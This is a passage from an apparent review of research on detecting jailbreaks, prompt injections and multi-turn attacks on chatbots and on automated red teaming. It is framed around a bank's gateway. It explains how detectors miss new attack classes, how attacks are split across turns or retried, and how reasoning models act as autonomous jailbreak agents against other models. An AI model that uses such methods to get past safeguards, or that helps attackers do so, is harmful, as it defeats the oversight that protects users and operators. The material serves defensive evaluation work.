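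The classifiers had not been trained on the attacks in the five sources, but those attacks were not especially novel. Fomin lists at least two of the sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, as harmful requests, separately from jailbreaks. LightGBM had been trained on collections of jailbreaks, so it may have missed plain requests because they lacked the tricks it had learned to recognise.

The ranking reversed on familiar prompts with altered spelling, where LightGBM detected 94.2% of attacks and the Gemma classifier 55.7%. A detector that does well on altered spelling can therefore do badly on attacks from a new source, and vice versa.

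### From a new dataset to a new class

A new dataset often contains old attack classes, so a good result on a left-out dataset may overstate how well a detector would handle a new class. Fomin also tried leaving out whole categories of attack, which better simulates a new class. AUC fell 2.8 points further than it did with one dataset left out at a time.

Most of the decline was in detecting plain harmful requests. The Llama probe caught 71.1% of these when Fomin left AdvBench and HarmBench out of training one at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out together. The two datasets are similar, so when only one was left out, the probe could learn from the other what it needed.

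For jailbreaks, accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%. But the probe had probably trained on similar attacks, because Fomin's jailbreak category contains only two datasets and at least two of the mixed datasets also include jailbreaks. The categories are also all well known, so even this test only approximates a new class of attack.

All these tests use fixed sets of attacks. Fomin cites published work showing that attackers who adapt to a detector can evade it even if it scores well on such sets.

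### Confidence when the attack is unfamiliar

A detector that misses a new attack could still help if it gave the message an uncertain score, because a gateway could send such messages to a slower detector or a person. This works only if the detector is reasonably well calibrated, meaning that its scores match the actual frequency of attacks. For example, about 10% of the messages that a well-calibrated detector scores at 0.1 are attacks.

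In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested the calibration of three released prompt-injection detectors. For each one, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then applied it unchanged to other kinds of attack. This table shows the results for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. The average scores are derived from Biswas's calibration errors.

| Type of attack | Average score | Share missed |
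|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.94 | 1.0% |
| Prompt injections sent directly | 0.23 | 53.2% |
| Scams and misinformation inserted in documents | 0.09 | 21.7% |
| Instructions in documents that change how the model behaves | 0.003 | 69.3% |

Jailbreaks are close to what the detector was built to catch, and it classified them with high confidence. For instructions hidden in documents, its average score fell almost to zero, which means it rated most of these attacks as clearly harmless. An average near 0.5 might have indicated uncertainty. All three detectors missed at least 69% of the attacks in the last row but no more than 14% of the jailbreaks.

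This detector caught most of the scams and misinformation despite their low scores because Biswas used a threshold of only 0.004. With a threshold of 0.5, it could have caught at most 19% of them, since a larger share would have pushed their average score above 0.09.

Biswas's main finding is that the detectors classify the attacks they miss as harmless with near-certainty. Much of this follows from how the study measures certainty. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, and the three thresholds ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, so every missed attack scored close to zero. Confidence was just as high for misses on the dataset used to set the threshold, so unfamiliarity with the attacks can't fully explain it.

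Biswas's warning that the usual measure of calibration can hide large errors on attacks is more useful. Prompt Guard 2 had an overall calibration error of 0.062 on the scams and misinformation, but an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone. The test contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a detector that gave every document a score of zero would have had an overall error of only 0.072. In the bank's traffic, where perhaps 0.1% of messages are attacks, the same detector's error would be 0.001.

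Biswas ran the hidden injections on two small open models, and about two in five worked. The attacks that the two larger detectors missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught.

Majhi and colleagues met the same problem with a system that passes a prompt to a larger model only when a cheap classifier is unsure. On the five held-out sources, the classifier confidently labelled 72.2% of the attacks harmless, giving them scores below 0.35, so the larger model never received them. This arrangement saves money on familiar traffic, but the classifier may be too confident that a new attack is harmless to send it for a second check.

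### Thresholds set on real traffic

A detector can rank attacks above harmless prompts and still miss most of the attacks if its threshold is too high. Biswas also tested a general language model as a judge. Its AUC for the behaviour-changing instructions was 0.909, but it missed 80.5% of them at the threshold chosen on the first dataset.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in detectors that read a language model's internal activations, as Fomin's probes do. A gateway in front of a closed model can't read these activations, because the provider returns only the model's output. Fomin suggests that the gateway's vendor could run a small open model alongside the closed one and read the open model's activations instead.

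The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on which of four language models' internals it read. The researchers had set the threshold using only 200 prompts, which leaves room for chance error, but they calculated that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%. A simple filter that measures how unusual a text is, without reading a model's internals, also flagged too many harmless prompts, at 12.2% to 17.4%.

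When the researchers reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, false positives returned to about 5%, but detection fell. MTK's average detection rate on Llama 2 across 12 attack families dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. With false positives limited to 1%, most of the bank's alarms would still be false, and none of the four detectors had an average detection rate above 41.6% on any model.

A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate. Suppose every attack in a class scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6%. The AUC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless prompts is above every attack's score, so the detector catches none of them. Nearly the same thing happened with MTK on Llama 2. For one attack family, the AUC was 0.942, and the detector caught 11.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a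 false-positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them.

The 12 families are all public, so the study does not test attacks that nobody has collected. However, the researchers trained one detector, a linear probe, on harmless prompts and harmful requests rather than on these jailbreaks. Of the tests in these studies, this one and Fomin's test on whole categories come closest to testing a new class of attack. With the threshold set for 5% false positives on real prompts, the probe's average detection rate ranged from 40.3% to 70.5% across the four models. On three models, it caught almost none of the attacks in one family.

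Tehabsim and colleagues also tried to fix such a gap. MTK compares each prompt with a stored set of harmful and harmless examples, so they replaced some of the harmful ones with examples from an attack family it was missing. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the target family and cut the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. So if the bank's vendor updates its detector in July to catch June's attack, the bank should rerun its older attacks too.

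## Experiments with attacks spread over several messages

A detector that checks one message at a time can classify every message correctly and still miss an attack. Nearly all the bank's customers who ask one of the ten questions about card security mean no harm, so the detector should let each question through. The attack is visible only in the whole conversation.

### Adding up weak signals

Suppose the bank's detector scores each message between 0 and 1, and the gateway blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more. If an attacker sends four messages that score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, all four get through.

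The bank could instead combine the scores. One simple method is to treat 1 minus each score as the chance that the message is harmless, multiply these chances and subtract the product from 1. For the four messages, this gives 1 − (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.65) = 0.73, so the gateway would block the conversation.

The rule also blocks harmless customers who talk for long enough. Ten harmless messages that score 0.10 each combine to 1 − 0.90¹⁰ = 0.65. After 13 such messages, the harmless conversation scores higher than the attack.

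The rule goes wrong because it treats the scores as independent probabilities. Messages in a conversation come from one person and are usually about one subject, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If the detector gives 0.10 to every ordinary question about cards, the rule treats ten such scores as separate evidence of an attack, though they all repeat the same small error. The rule also estimates the chance that at least one message is an attack, which is the wrong measure when the harm comes from the combination of messages.

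A better rule compares each score with the usual score of a harmless message. CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), a statistical method from 1954, adds up the differences and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the log-odds of each score, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)). If harmless messages usually score 0.10, the log-odds of the four attack messages exceed the baseline by 0.81, 1.10, 1.35 and 1.58, for a total of 4.84. The ten harmless messages total zero.

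In practice, a customer whose card has been stolen may innocently send several messages that score above the baseline, so the bank still has to choose a threshold for the total and accept some false alarms.

### What builds up over a conversation

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) divides multi-turn attacks into five classes by how the risk accumulates.

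| Class | What builds up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Pieces of a forbidden answer | Ordinary questions about card security add up to help with fraud |
| Behavioural conditioning | The model's willingness to comply | A user keeps pressing for investment advice until the chatbot gives some |
| Aggregation leakage | Facts about a person or organisation | Separate answers about an employee together reveal where to find her |
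| Intent drift | Distance from the original purpose | A chat about a disputed payment turns into one about making false claims |
| Context poisoning | Misleading text in the history | The chatbot relies on a bank policy that the user invented earlier |

A detector that works for one class of attack may be useless for another. In behavioural conditioning, the model refuses at first and then complies, which is a pattern a detector can look for. A fragmentation attack may involve no refusal and no change of subject.

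Datasets also contain these classes in very different proportions. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 48,339 attack conversations. In about half of them, the user presents a harmful request as something respectable, such as research or fiction. In only 4%, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions, as in the bank's fraud example. A detector could have a high overall detection rate on such a mixture and still miss most attacks that split the goal.

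Some of these conversations don't need a conversation-level detector, because one that reads each message separately has a fair chance of catching them. In one group, a single adversarial message appears late in an otherwise harmless chat. In another, the user rewords a refused request until the model complies.

### Ordinary guardrails against multi-turn attacks

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested nine guardrails against single-message and multi-turn jailbreaks aimed at Llama 3 (8 billion parameters). One multi-turn test used 600 queries prepared in advance. The other used an attacker model to test 100 harmful goals, with the model revising its messages based on the target's replies.

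The researchers measured the share of attacks that each guardrail let through and the share that succeeded by also drawing a harmful answer from the model. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. This table covers four guardrails that check prompts. The single-message column uses 1,000 jailbreaks collected from real users.

| Guardrail | Single-message jailbreaks passed | Prepared multi-turn attacks passed | Prepared multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Adaptive multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
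|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22.7% | 91% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 99.5% | 22.5% | 91% |
| Llama Guard | 56.3% | 96.7% | 22.0% | 91% |
| WildGuard | 3.3% | 75.7% | 15.0% | 96% |
| GuardReasoner | 0.9% | 74.0% | 14.3% | 92% |

Prompt Guard stopped all the single-message jailbreaks but only three of the 600 prepared multi-turn attacks. The versions of Prompt Guard and Llama Guard tested were earlier than those in Cloudflare's AI Gateway.

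Most of the prepared attacks that got past a guardrail still failed, because the model didn't give a fully harmful answer. About 19% of the attacks that GuardReasoner let through succeeded. The success rates with and without GuardReasoner imply that about 32% of the attacks it caught would have succeeded, so it tended to catch the more dangerous ones.

Checking replies instead of prompts lowered the success rate of the prepared attacks from 14.3% to 10.7% with GuardReasoner, but made almost no difference with WildGuard or Llama Guard. GuardReasoner's pass rate fell much further, from 74.0% to 10.7%, but the two pass rates are not comparable because Wang and colleagues count only harmful replies that get through when a guard checks replies.

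With SmoothLLM, the defence that alters copies of a prompt, the success rate of the prepared attacks rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. It rose by a similar amount on Vicuna, an older model that was also tested. A defence can make a model less safe, but the paper does not explain why this one would increase the success rate fourfold, so the result looks like a fault in the test.

The adaptive attack succeeded at least 85% of the time against every guardrail except GradientCuff, which lowered its success rate to 64%. On Vicuna, however, 93% of the attacks succeeded even against GradientCuff. GradientCuff also wouldn't work with a closed model, because it needs access to the model's internal calculations. The test used only 100 goals and the attacker wrote new messages each time, so differences of a few points between the other guardrails mean little.

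Wang and colleagues conclude that "session-level" guardrails are also vulnerable to advanced multi-turn attacks. They use that term for the three guardrails that read a prompt together with its reply. Their results are therefore good evidence that checking the reply is not enough, but much weaker evidence about detectors designed to follow a whole conversation.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

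An alarm is of limited use if the customer already has the harmful answer. Yan and colleagues measure the alarm's timing with detection lead, the number of turns from the first alarm to the first harmful reply. The lead is positive if the alarm came first. A reply counts as harmful if at least two of three classifiers flag it.

The researchers tested five guardrails that judge each turn separately, on three datasets of multi-turn attacks. In every dataset, each of the five flagged the attack an average of 0.07 to 0.89 turns after the first harmful reply. SafeDream, the researchers' own detector, flagged it an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before that reply.

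These averages make the ordinary guardrails look somewhat worse than they might be in a gateway. A lead of zero means the alarm came on the same turn as the harmful reply, which a gateway could still block if it checks each reply before releasing it. The test also made late alarms more likely for WildGuard, the slowest of the five on two datasets, because the researchers ran it on replies rather than prompts.

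The formula for the average detection lead also doesn't show how to count attacks that never set off an alarm and so have no lead. On the largest dataset, the five guardrails missed between 27% and 48% of the attacks.

Whether an alarm comes before the harm also depends on how a harmful reply is defined. If a flag from one classifier is enough, SafeDream's average lead on the largest dataset falls from 1.11 turns to −1.53, which means it too fires late. If all three classifiers must agree, SafeDream's lead is 1.54 turns, and GuardReasoner, one of the five ordinary guardrails, also fires early, by 0.25 turns. SafeDream fires earliest on average under every definition, so that finding is more reliable than the finding that it fires before the harm.

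SafeDream reads the internal activations of the model it protects, in this case Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. It turns them into a risk score at each turn and adds up the scores with CUSUM. When the total is high but still below the alarm threshold, a small network simulates how the conversation might continue. It runs eight three-turn simulations with messages from known attacks and eight with harmless messages. If the risk rises much more in the attack simulations, SafeDream raises the alarm early.

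Yan and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. Removing the simulations cut the lead from 1.11 to 0.53 turns. Removing CUSUM increased the lead to 1.49 turns, but also increased the share of harmless conversations flagged from 7.9% to 13.8%. When only attacks were simulated, the detector flagged 25.6% of harmless conversations because it had nothing to compare the rising risk with.

On the largest dataset, SafeDream detected 88.7% of attacks. The ordinary guardrails detected 52% to 73% and flagged 15% to 22% of harmless conversations. The dataset comes from the same attack system as Wang and colleagues' adaptive test, but its conversations were written in advance, so the attacker could not respond to SafeDream's alarms.

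The researchers also argue that single turns carry too little evidence. A version of their network that processed each turn separately had an AUC of 0.517, hardly better than guessing. But SelfDefend, one of the ordinary guardrails, also judges turns separately and had an AUC of 0.818 on the same dataset. This suggests that single messages contain a fair amount of evidence, even if a detector does better with the whole conversation.

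### Tracking the direction of a conversation

Mishra and colleagues track three signals instead of the model's activations, so their design would also work in front of a closed model. The signals are how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information the replies have disclosed about each person or organisation, and whether the model is refusing less often.

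A weighted sum of the signals detected attacks poorly, with an AUC of 0.598 on 1,200 synthetic eight-message conversations, half of them attacks. At a threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations. CRA-Net, a small neural network that processes the signals turn by turn, had an AUC of 0.993.

Much of that improvement came from the network memorising wording. The researchers had built the conversations from 75 templates. When they had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each template, then retrained and retested the network on new conversations, its AUC fell to 0.829. A version called CRA-Net DA, trained so that the class of attack can't be inferred from its internal summary of a conversation, scored 0.919 on both sets. On the paraphrased set, it flagged 17.5% of harmless conversations at the 90% setting.

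Ready-made models did better when they were given the whole transcript. GPT-4o-mini separated the attacks from the harmless conversations perfectly. On a larger set of 2,000 conversations with five classes of attack, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both had AUCs above 0.99 without being trained on them. Ordinary guardrails may therefore perform poorly partly because they receive too little of the conversation, and a gateway can send them more.

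Mishra and colleagues recommend their network as a lighter alternative that can produce a score after each message. The network itself is very fast, but calculating the signals it needs took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-message conversation, compared with the 84 milliseconds Llama Guard took to process the whole transcript. In a conversation with 128 user messages, the signals took 1.7 seconds per turn because the program recalculated them over the growing history.

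### Reading the whole conversation more cheaply

Long transcripts take a lot of computation to process because the kind of network behind most language models compares every token with every other. A conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, which requires about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer. Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler reduce the number of comparisons by processing the conversation in two stages.

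The first network encodes each turn separately and produces a short numerical summary of it. This takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer (24 × 256²). A second network then relates the summaries to one another and can also use individual words from any turn. The design drops text beyond 256 tokens per turn and keeps only the latest 24 turns, so it could miss the beginning of a very slow attack or an instruction deep in a pasted document.

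Zscaler's detector flagged 92.1% of the attacks and 2.8% of the harmless conversations in a test set of 14,038. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general models tested, flagged 78.3% of the attacks and 5.8% of the harmless conversations. The same kind of model scored perfectly on the synthetic conversations that Mishra and colleagues generated, which suggests those conversations were much easier.

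The comparison favours Zscaler's detector, because its makers had trained it on 98,626 conversations with much the same range of attack strategies as the test. They were careful to exclude copies, removing test conversations that shared an opening, an ending or certain longer passages with the training data, but this doesn't exclude familiar strategies. Hu and colleagues call the test out-of-distribution but describe no strategy that they kept out of training.

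More context doesn't help every model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 detected 36.2% of attacks when it saw only the last four turns. When it examined the full conversation from three angles and took a majority vote, it detected 37.0%, with nearly the same false-positive rate. A bank should therefore check whether sending its judge the full history improves detection before paying for the extra text.

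Training the detector to relate turns to one another made a clearer difference. Replacing the second network with a plain average of the turn summaries lowered detection from 92.1% to 75.6% and raised false positives from 2.8% to 4.6%.

These results are for conversations that had already ended. The detector read everything except the model's final reply, including any harmful replies from earlier turns. Some of the 92.1% may therefore be attacks that had already succeeded. Hu and colleagues describe how the detector could score a conversation after each message, but their main results don't show how early it would flag an attack.

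The three designs used different data, so the detection rates in this table can't rank them.

| Design | Main attack data | Compared with | Detection / false positives | Attack class held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDream (Yan and colleagues) | 30,695 attack conversations | Five guardrails and three retrained models | 88.7% / 7.9% | No |
| CRA-Net DA (Mishra and colleagues) | 600 synthetic attack conversations, paraphrased | Signal-based detectors and models that read the transcript | About 90% / 17.5% | Yes, in separate tests |
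| Two-stage network (Hu and colleagues) | 48,339 attacks for training, 5,856 for testing | Claude and Llama models | 92.1% / 2.8% | None described |

### New classes of multi-turn attack

Only Mishra and colleagues held out whole classes. They trained their networks on four of five classes and tested them on the fifth, then repeated this for each class. The average AUC was 0.63 for the plain network and 0.65 for CRA-Net DA.

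The averages combine very different results for different classes of attack. For behavioural conditioning, both networks had an AUC of 1.00 without training on any examples of it, presumably because weakening refusals look similar whatever the subject. For fragmentation, the class that includes the bank's ten questions, CRA-Net DA had an AUC of 0.26. It gave the harmless conversation the higher score in about three-quarters of pairs, so training on the other classes had made it worse than random guessing.

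Some of the poor results come from how the researchers built the data. In the aggregation class, many harmless conversations are about famous historical figures, while the attacks are about invented people. The program that looks for sensitive information finds more names in the harmless conversations and rates them as riskier. A better program might not make that mistake, but the example shows how easily a detector can learn something irrelevant.

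Training on more classes helped. For the three classes in both versions of the test, the plain network's average AUC rose from 0.38 with two training classes to 0.59 with four. However, 0.59 is still close to guessing, and the attacks were synthetic and came from known classes.

SafeDream might have similar trouble with a new class of attack. Its simulations draw on messages from the attacks in its training data, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it may need retraining for unfamiliar attack families. If June's attack on the bank belonged to a new class, these experiments give little reason to expect a conversation-level detector to stop it on the first day.

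Detectors may perform better when only the source of the attacks is new. Mishra and colleagues also took the networks they had trained on synthetic data and tested them on 750 multi-turn attacks from a human red-teaming dataset. The plain network had an AUC of 0.919, but at the threshold chosen beforehand it detected only 20.7% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. The attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, so the network may partly have been telling the collections apart rather than detecting attacks, as Fomin found with single prompts.

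Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.997 in this test and Llama Guard 3 only 0.695, although the two had been almost equal on the synthetic conversations. But the results for Qwen3Guard contain an error, because they also show it flagging every harmless chat when it detects 90% of attacks, which is impossible with so high an AUC.

### What counts as a harmless conversation

Multi-turn tests also need harmless conversations for comparison, and choosing them poorly can make the test trivial. In one version of a public dataset called CoSafe, every gradual attack has three user messages and every harmless conversation has one. Mishra and colleagues point out that a program that only counts messages gets a perfect score. For this reason, they gave all their own synthetic conversations eight user messages.

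Matching the subject matter as well makes a test harder, but the test can still leave out difficult cases. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same topic as each attack, then discarded any conversation in which at least one of their three classifiers flagged a turn. This probably removed many borderline conversations, so SafeDream might flag more than 7.9% of conversations at a bank.

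Thresholds set on synthetic data can also fail on real chats. When Mishra and colleagues set a threshold to catch 90% of synthetic attacks from the five classes, the plain network flagged 80% of real harmless chats and CRA-Net DA flagged all of them. Raising CRA-Net DA's threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 cut its false-positive rate on 1,000 real chats from 100% to zero, and it still caught every synthetic attack in the test. The researchers recommend setting the threshold this way. But because such a small change made so large a difference, a modest shift in the bank's traffic could undo the improvement.

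Hu and colleagues used the most varied harmless conversations, including real chatbot exchanges and synthetic ones that resemble attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about 3% of the bank's alarms would be caused by attacks, even at their false-positive rate of 2.8%.

A detector that checks each message separately would need a false-positive rate of about 0.6% per message to match Zscaler's 2.8% over a conversation with five user messages, assuming its errors are independent. But Zscaler's figure assumes one verdict per conversation. Its detector would have more chances to raise a false alarm if a gateway ran it after every message.

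### How much comes from repeated tries

Some multi-turn attacks may succeed mainly because the attacker gets several tries. A person who rephrases a refused request nine times in one chat has made ten attempts, and one of them may work for reasons unrelated to the earlier messages. Comparing these attacks with a jailbreak that gets one attempt would then exaggerate the danger of spreading an attack over a conversation.

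In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the prepared multi-turn attacks succeeded 22.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 91%. Extra attempts could plausibly explain this gap, since nine independent attempts with a 22.7% chance each would succeed at least once in 90% of cases. Luo and Han's earlier result supports this, since plain harmful requests succeeded far more often against Vicuna when the researchers allowed 80 attempts instead of five.

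Repetition doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested an automated single-message attack that could query the model up to 200 times. It succeeded on 49% of the same 100 goals, compared with 91% for the adaptive multi-turn attack. This comparison is also imperfect, because the two attacks used different attacker models and revision methods. A fair test would give both the same attacker model and the same number of messages to the target.

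Repeated tries are easier for the bank to stop, because each one gives an ordinary detector another chance to catch the request, and a run of refusals is itself a warning sign. The bank could count refusals and slow down or close a chat after several. It would have to count them by account, because a new chat starts with an empty history.

Counting refusals would not stop the attack that used ten questions on card security, because the chatbot would have answered every one. The gateway needs a detector that analyzes the questions together, but fragmentation was the attack class on which CRA-Net DA did worst when its training contained no examples of that class.

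## Tests of whether automated red teaming finds new attacks

An automated red-teaming suite can replay known attacks, search for new wordings within a known attack class, or find a new class. If June's attack on the bank's chatbot belongs to a new class, a suite could have revealed the weakness in February only if it could find new classes. A high success rate doesn't show that a suite can do this, because rewording an old trick until it works also produces successes. To show that it can, a tester has to compare its successful attacks with those already in circulation and find at least one that works in a different way.

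### Attacking by hand and by script

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares automated and manual attacks using records of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Dreadnode's practice site, Crucible, between February 2024 and March 2025. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the testing company that CrowdStrike plans to buy. People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked by hand.

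In each of the 30 capture-the-flag challenges, the player has to obtain a secret string from a system that runs on a language model. Scoring is easy because the player either has the right string or doesn't. Players could choose to type into a web chat or send messages from a program, and Dreadnode supplied sample code for the second option.

The researchers worked out afterwards who had used automation. They first applied simple rules, such as treating sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They then used a classifier and two language models to help sort the less obvious sessions.

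The percentages measure how many challenges players eventually solved. Only 1.97% of single attempts succeeded. The automated group has 347 player-challenge pairs, about 5% of the total, and in 187 of them the player also attacked by hand. Players solved the challenge in 63.1% of these mixed pairs and 76.9% of the purely automated ones.

The gap between 69.5% and 47.6% doesn't measure what automation adds, because automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0. If every attempt had an independent 1.97% chance of success, a session of eight attempts would succeed about 15% of the time and a session of 472 almost always, so the number of attempts alone could produce a large gap. The rules for sorting sessions further skew the comparison, since someone who gave up after five messages would normally count as a manual failure.

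The players who wrote scripts were probably also more skilled and persistent than the rest, which would overstate the benefit of automation. Difficulty also affected whether players automated, which would understate the benefit. Mulla and colleagues point out that players have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, and more reason to automate a very hard one, so more of the easy wins would be manual.

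A fair experiment would randomly assign players to use scripts or type messages by hand, and give everyone the same challenges. Limiting both groups to the same number of attempts would show whether scripts produce better messages, while limiting them to the same number of hours would show whether automation is the better use of a tester's time.

Even that experiment would mostly measure the search for new wordings. In one example, an automated session failed 613 times before a variation worked. A script can continue long after a person would give up, but in this dataset a person had usually chosen what it would try. Mulla and colleagues do not report whether any successful attack belonged to a new class.

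QAwerk's *LLM Red Teaming Tools Compared*, a marketing blog post by a software-testing company, misrepresents these figures. It gives 69.5% as the success rate of red-teaming tools "in controlled studies" and says that the remaining 30%, including novel attacks, requires human testers. Dreadnode's study was not controlled and did not test commercial tools. The remaining 30% are challenges that players using automation failed to solve, so the figure does not measure how many attacks only people can find.

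### Reasoning models as attackers

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) let the attacker model run the whole conversation. They used four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to attack nine target models. For each of 70 harmful goals, every attacker held a ten-turn conversation with every target. Three models scored each reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

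Their paper, in *Nature Communications*, reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 goals drew a top-scoring reply at least once. Each goal was tried in 36 conversations, one for every pairing of attacker and target. The results for individual attackers and targets also combine several conversations per goal.

| What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Goals that succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings | 97.14% |
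| Goals that DeepSeek-R1, the best attacker, achieved against at least one target | 90% |
| Goals that Qwen3 235B, the worst attacker, achieved against at least one target | 12.86% |
| Goals on which at least one attacker succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Goals on which at least one attacker succeeded against Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |
| Replies with the top score in the most successful category, cybercrime | 7.89% |

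The bank has one chatbot and might use one attacker model, so it should not expect a success rate near 97% from this method. The targets also date from 2025 or earlier. The three judges gave similar scores overall but agreed only moderately on the exact score, which matters because a 4 counts as a failure.

Hagendorff and colleagues gave the attackers instructions that suggested ways to persuade the target and explained how to handle refusals. A brief instruction to jailbreak the target did not appear to work without this guidance. The attackers mostly used the suggested strategies and showed "little additional creativity".

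The results still depended heavily on the attacking model. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, received the same instructions in a smaller test and got the top score in only four of 900 replies. The reasoning models were therefore much better at carrying out known strategies in conversation, although Qwen3 235B did poorly despite being one. This ability would help the bank test its chatbot against gradual persuasion, but only if someone had already thought to test for it.

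The study could also have missed a new kind of multi-turn attack, because another model labelled the strategies in each of the attacker's messages separately. The researchers acknowledge that this can't capture a strategy that unfolds over several messages.

The targets had no gateway, only a standard instruction to be helpful. In another test with ten goals, the researchers added a reminder to every incoming message that the model should refuse if the conversation had included or escalated towards a harmful request. Only five of DeepSeek-R1's 900 messages then produced a top-scoring reply. A gateway could easily add such a reminder, but the researchers did not measure how many harmless requests the model would then refuse.

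### Attacks that a program proposes

A suite would have a better chance of finding a new class of attack if it could propose its own methods. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system in which an agent proposes attacks and adds them to a library. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the system's success rate was 75% with human-designed attacks and 78% with only the agent's attacks. With both, the rate was 82% in the paper's results table but 86% in its text.

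Automated attacks can therefore work about as well as human ones, at least on this model. But the success rates don't show whether the agent found a new class of attack or produced effective variants of old ones. To find out, the researchers could mix the two sets of attacks and have specialists sort them by how they work, without telling them where each attack came from. If a group contained only the agent's attacks, it might be a new class, and the specialists could then check whether earlier publications describe it.

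Tests are also more convincing when different people build the attacker and the defence. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes a competition that Amazon ran this way. Five university teams built automated attackers, five built safe coding assistants, and the two sides competed through multi-turn conversations in a series of tournaments. Amazon chose automated attackers because testing by people can be too expensive on a large scale.

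This tournament format avoids the circularity of a vendor testing its filter with its own attacks. It also shows whether an automated attacker works against defences that its makers did not design. However, a team can win with a well-executed old attack, so a tournament score does not measure novelty. To measure that, the organisers would have to classify the winning attacks as well as count them.

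### Successes that the scorer misses

A suite could carry out a new class of attack successfully without anyone noticing if its scorer doesn't detect the harmful response. If the scorer searches for telltale words and the chatbot gives the harmful information in different ones, the report will list the attack as a failure and the chatbot will look safe.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much garak's results depend on the scorer. They ran attacks in 25 categories against three models and collected about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. They scored the same pairs with garak's own scorers, most of which use fixed rules, and with a language model as a judge. In 22 of the 25 categories, the verdicts differed on more than 5% of the pairs, and in six, on more than half.

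The researchers used another language model as a referee. In the 22 categories with frequent disagreement, garak's scorers matched the referee's verdict 72% of the time and the judge matched it 89%. Garak's overall accuracy may be higher than 72%, since this figure leaves out the three categories where the scorers nearly always agreed. The referee may also make some of the same mistakes as the judge. It matched 93% of the labels that one of the researchers assigned by hand to 200 pairs.

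These accuracy figures combine missed successes, which lower the reported attack success rate, with false ones, which raise it, so they don't show whether garak makes systems look safer or more vulnerable than they are. If *p* is the true attack success rate, *s* the share of successes that the scorer recognises and *f* the share of failures that it counts as successes, the reported rate is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

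Suppose 10% of attacks on the bank's chatbot succeed. A scorer that detects half of them and makes no other mistakes reports a 5% success rate. If it also counts 5% of the failed attacks as successes, it reports 9.5%. That total is nearly right, but almost half of the attacks listed as weaknesses for the bank didn't work, and the list omits half of those that did.

The bank could correct the total if it knew *s* and *f*, but *s* can vary between attack classes. A scorer might detect 90% of successes from familiar jailbreaks and none from a new class. The suite could then break the chatbot a thousand times with the new attack and report no successes, and a correction based on familiar attacks would not fix the count.

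In a suite that revises its attacks, marking a successful attack as a failure may also lead the attacker model to abandon a method that works, while marking a failed attack as a success may cause the suite to stop before it finds a real one.

The bank should therefore have someone read a sample of the apparent failures as well as the reported successes. If that person reads 300 random failures out of 10,000 and finds no successful attacks, the share of missed successes is at most about 1% by the 3/*n* bound. That could still be 100 successful attacks, which could include a new class of attack.

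A language model is usually a more accurate scorer than fixed rules, and it need not cost much. In tests by Erez and colleagues, replacing only the few garak scorers with the most room for improvement with a language model raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan. Replacing all of them raised accuracy to 89.3% and added $5.25. Replacing 17 gave the highest accuracy, 89.9%, because fixed rules were more accurate in some categories.

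The judge's success rates still had a wide margin of error, up to 33 percentage points in either direction. Erez and colleagues calculated the margin for each category from how often the referee disagreed with the judge. Each margin is an upper limit on the error, because missed and false successes partly cancel out. The margins depended more on the type of attack than on the model under test, so if the bank keeps the same attacks and scorer, it can trust a comparison between two versions of its chatbot more than either success rate alone.

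### Weaknesses that two suites miss

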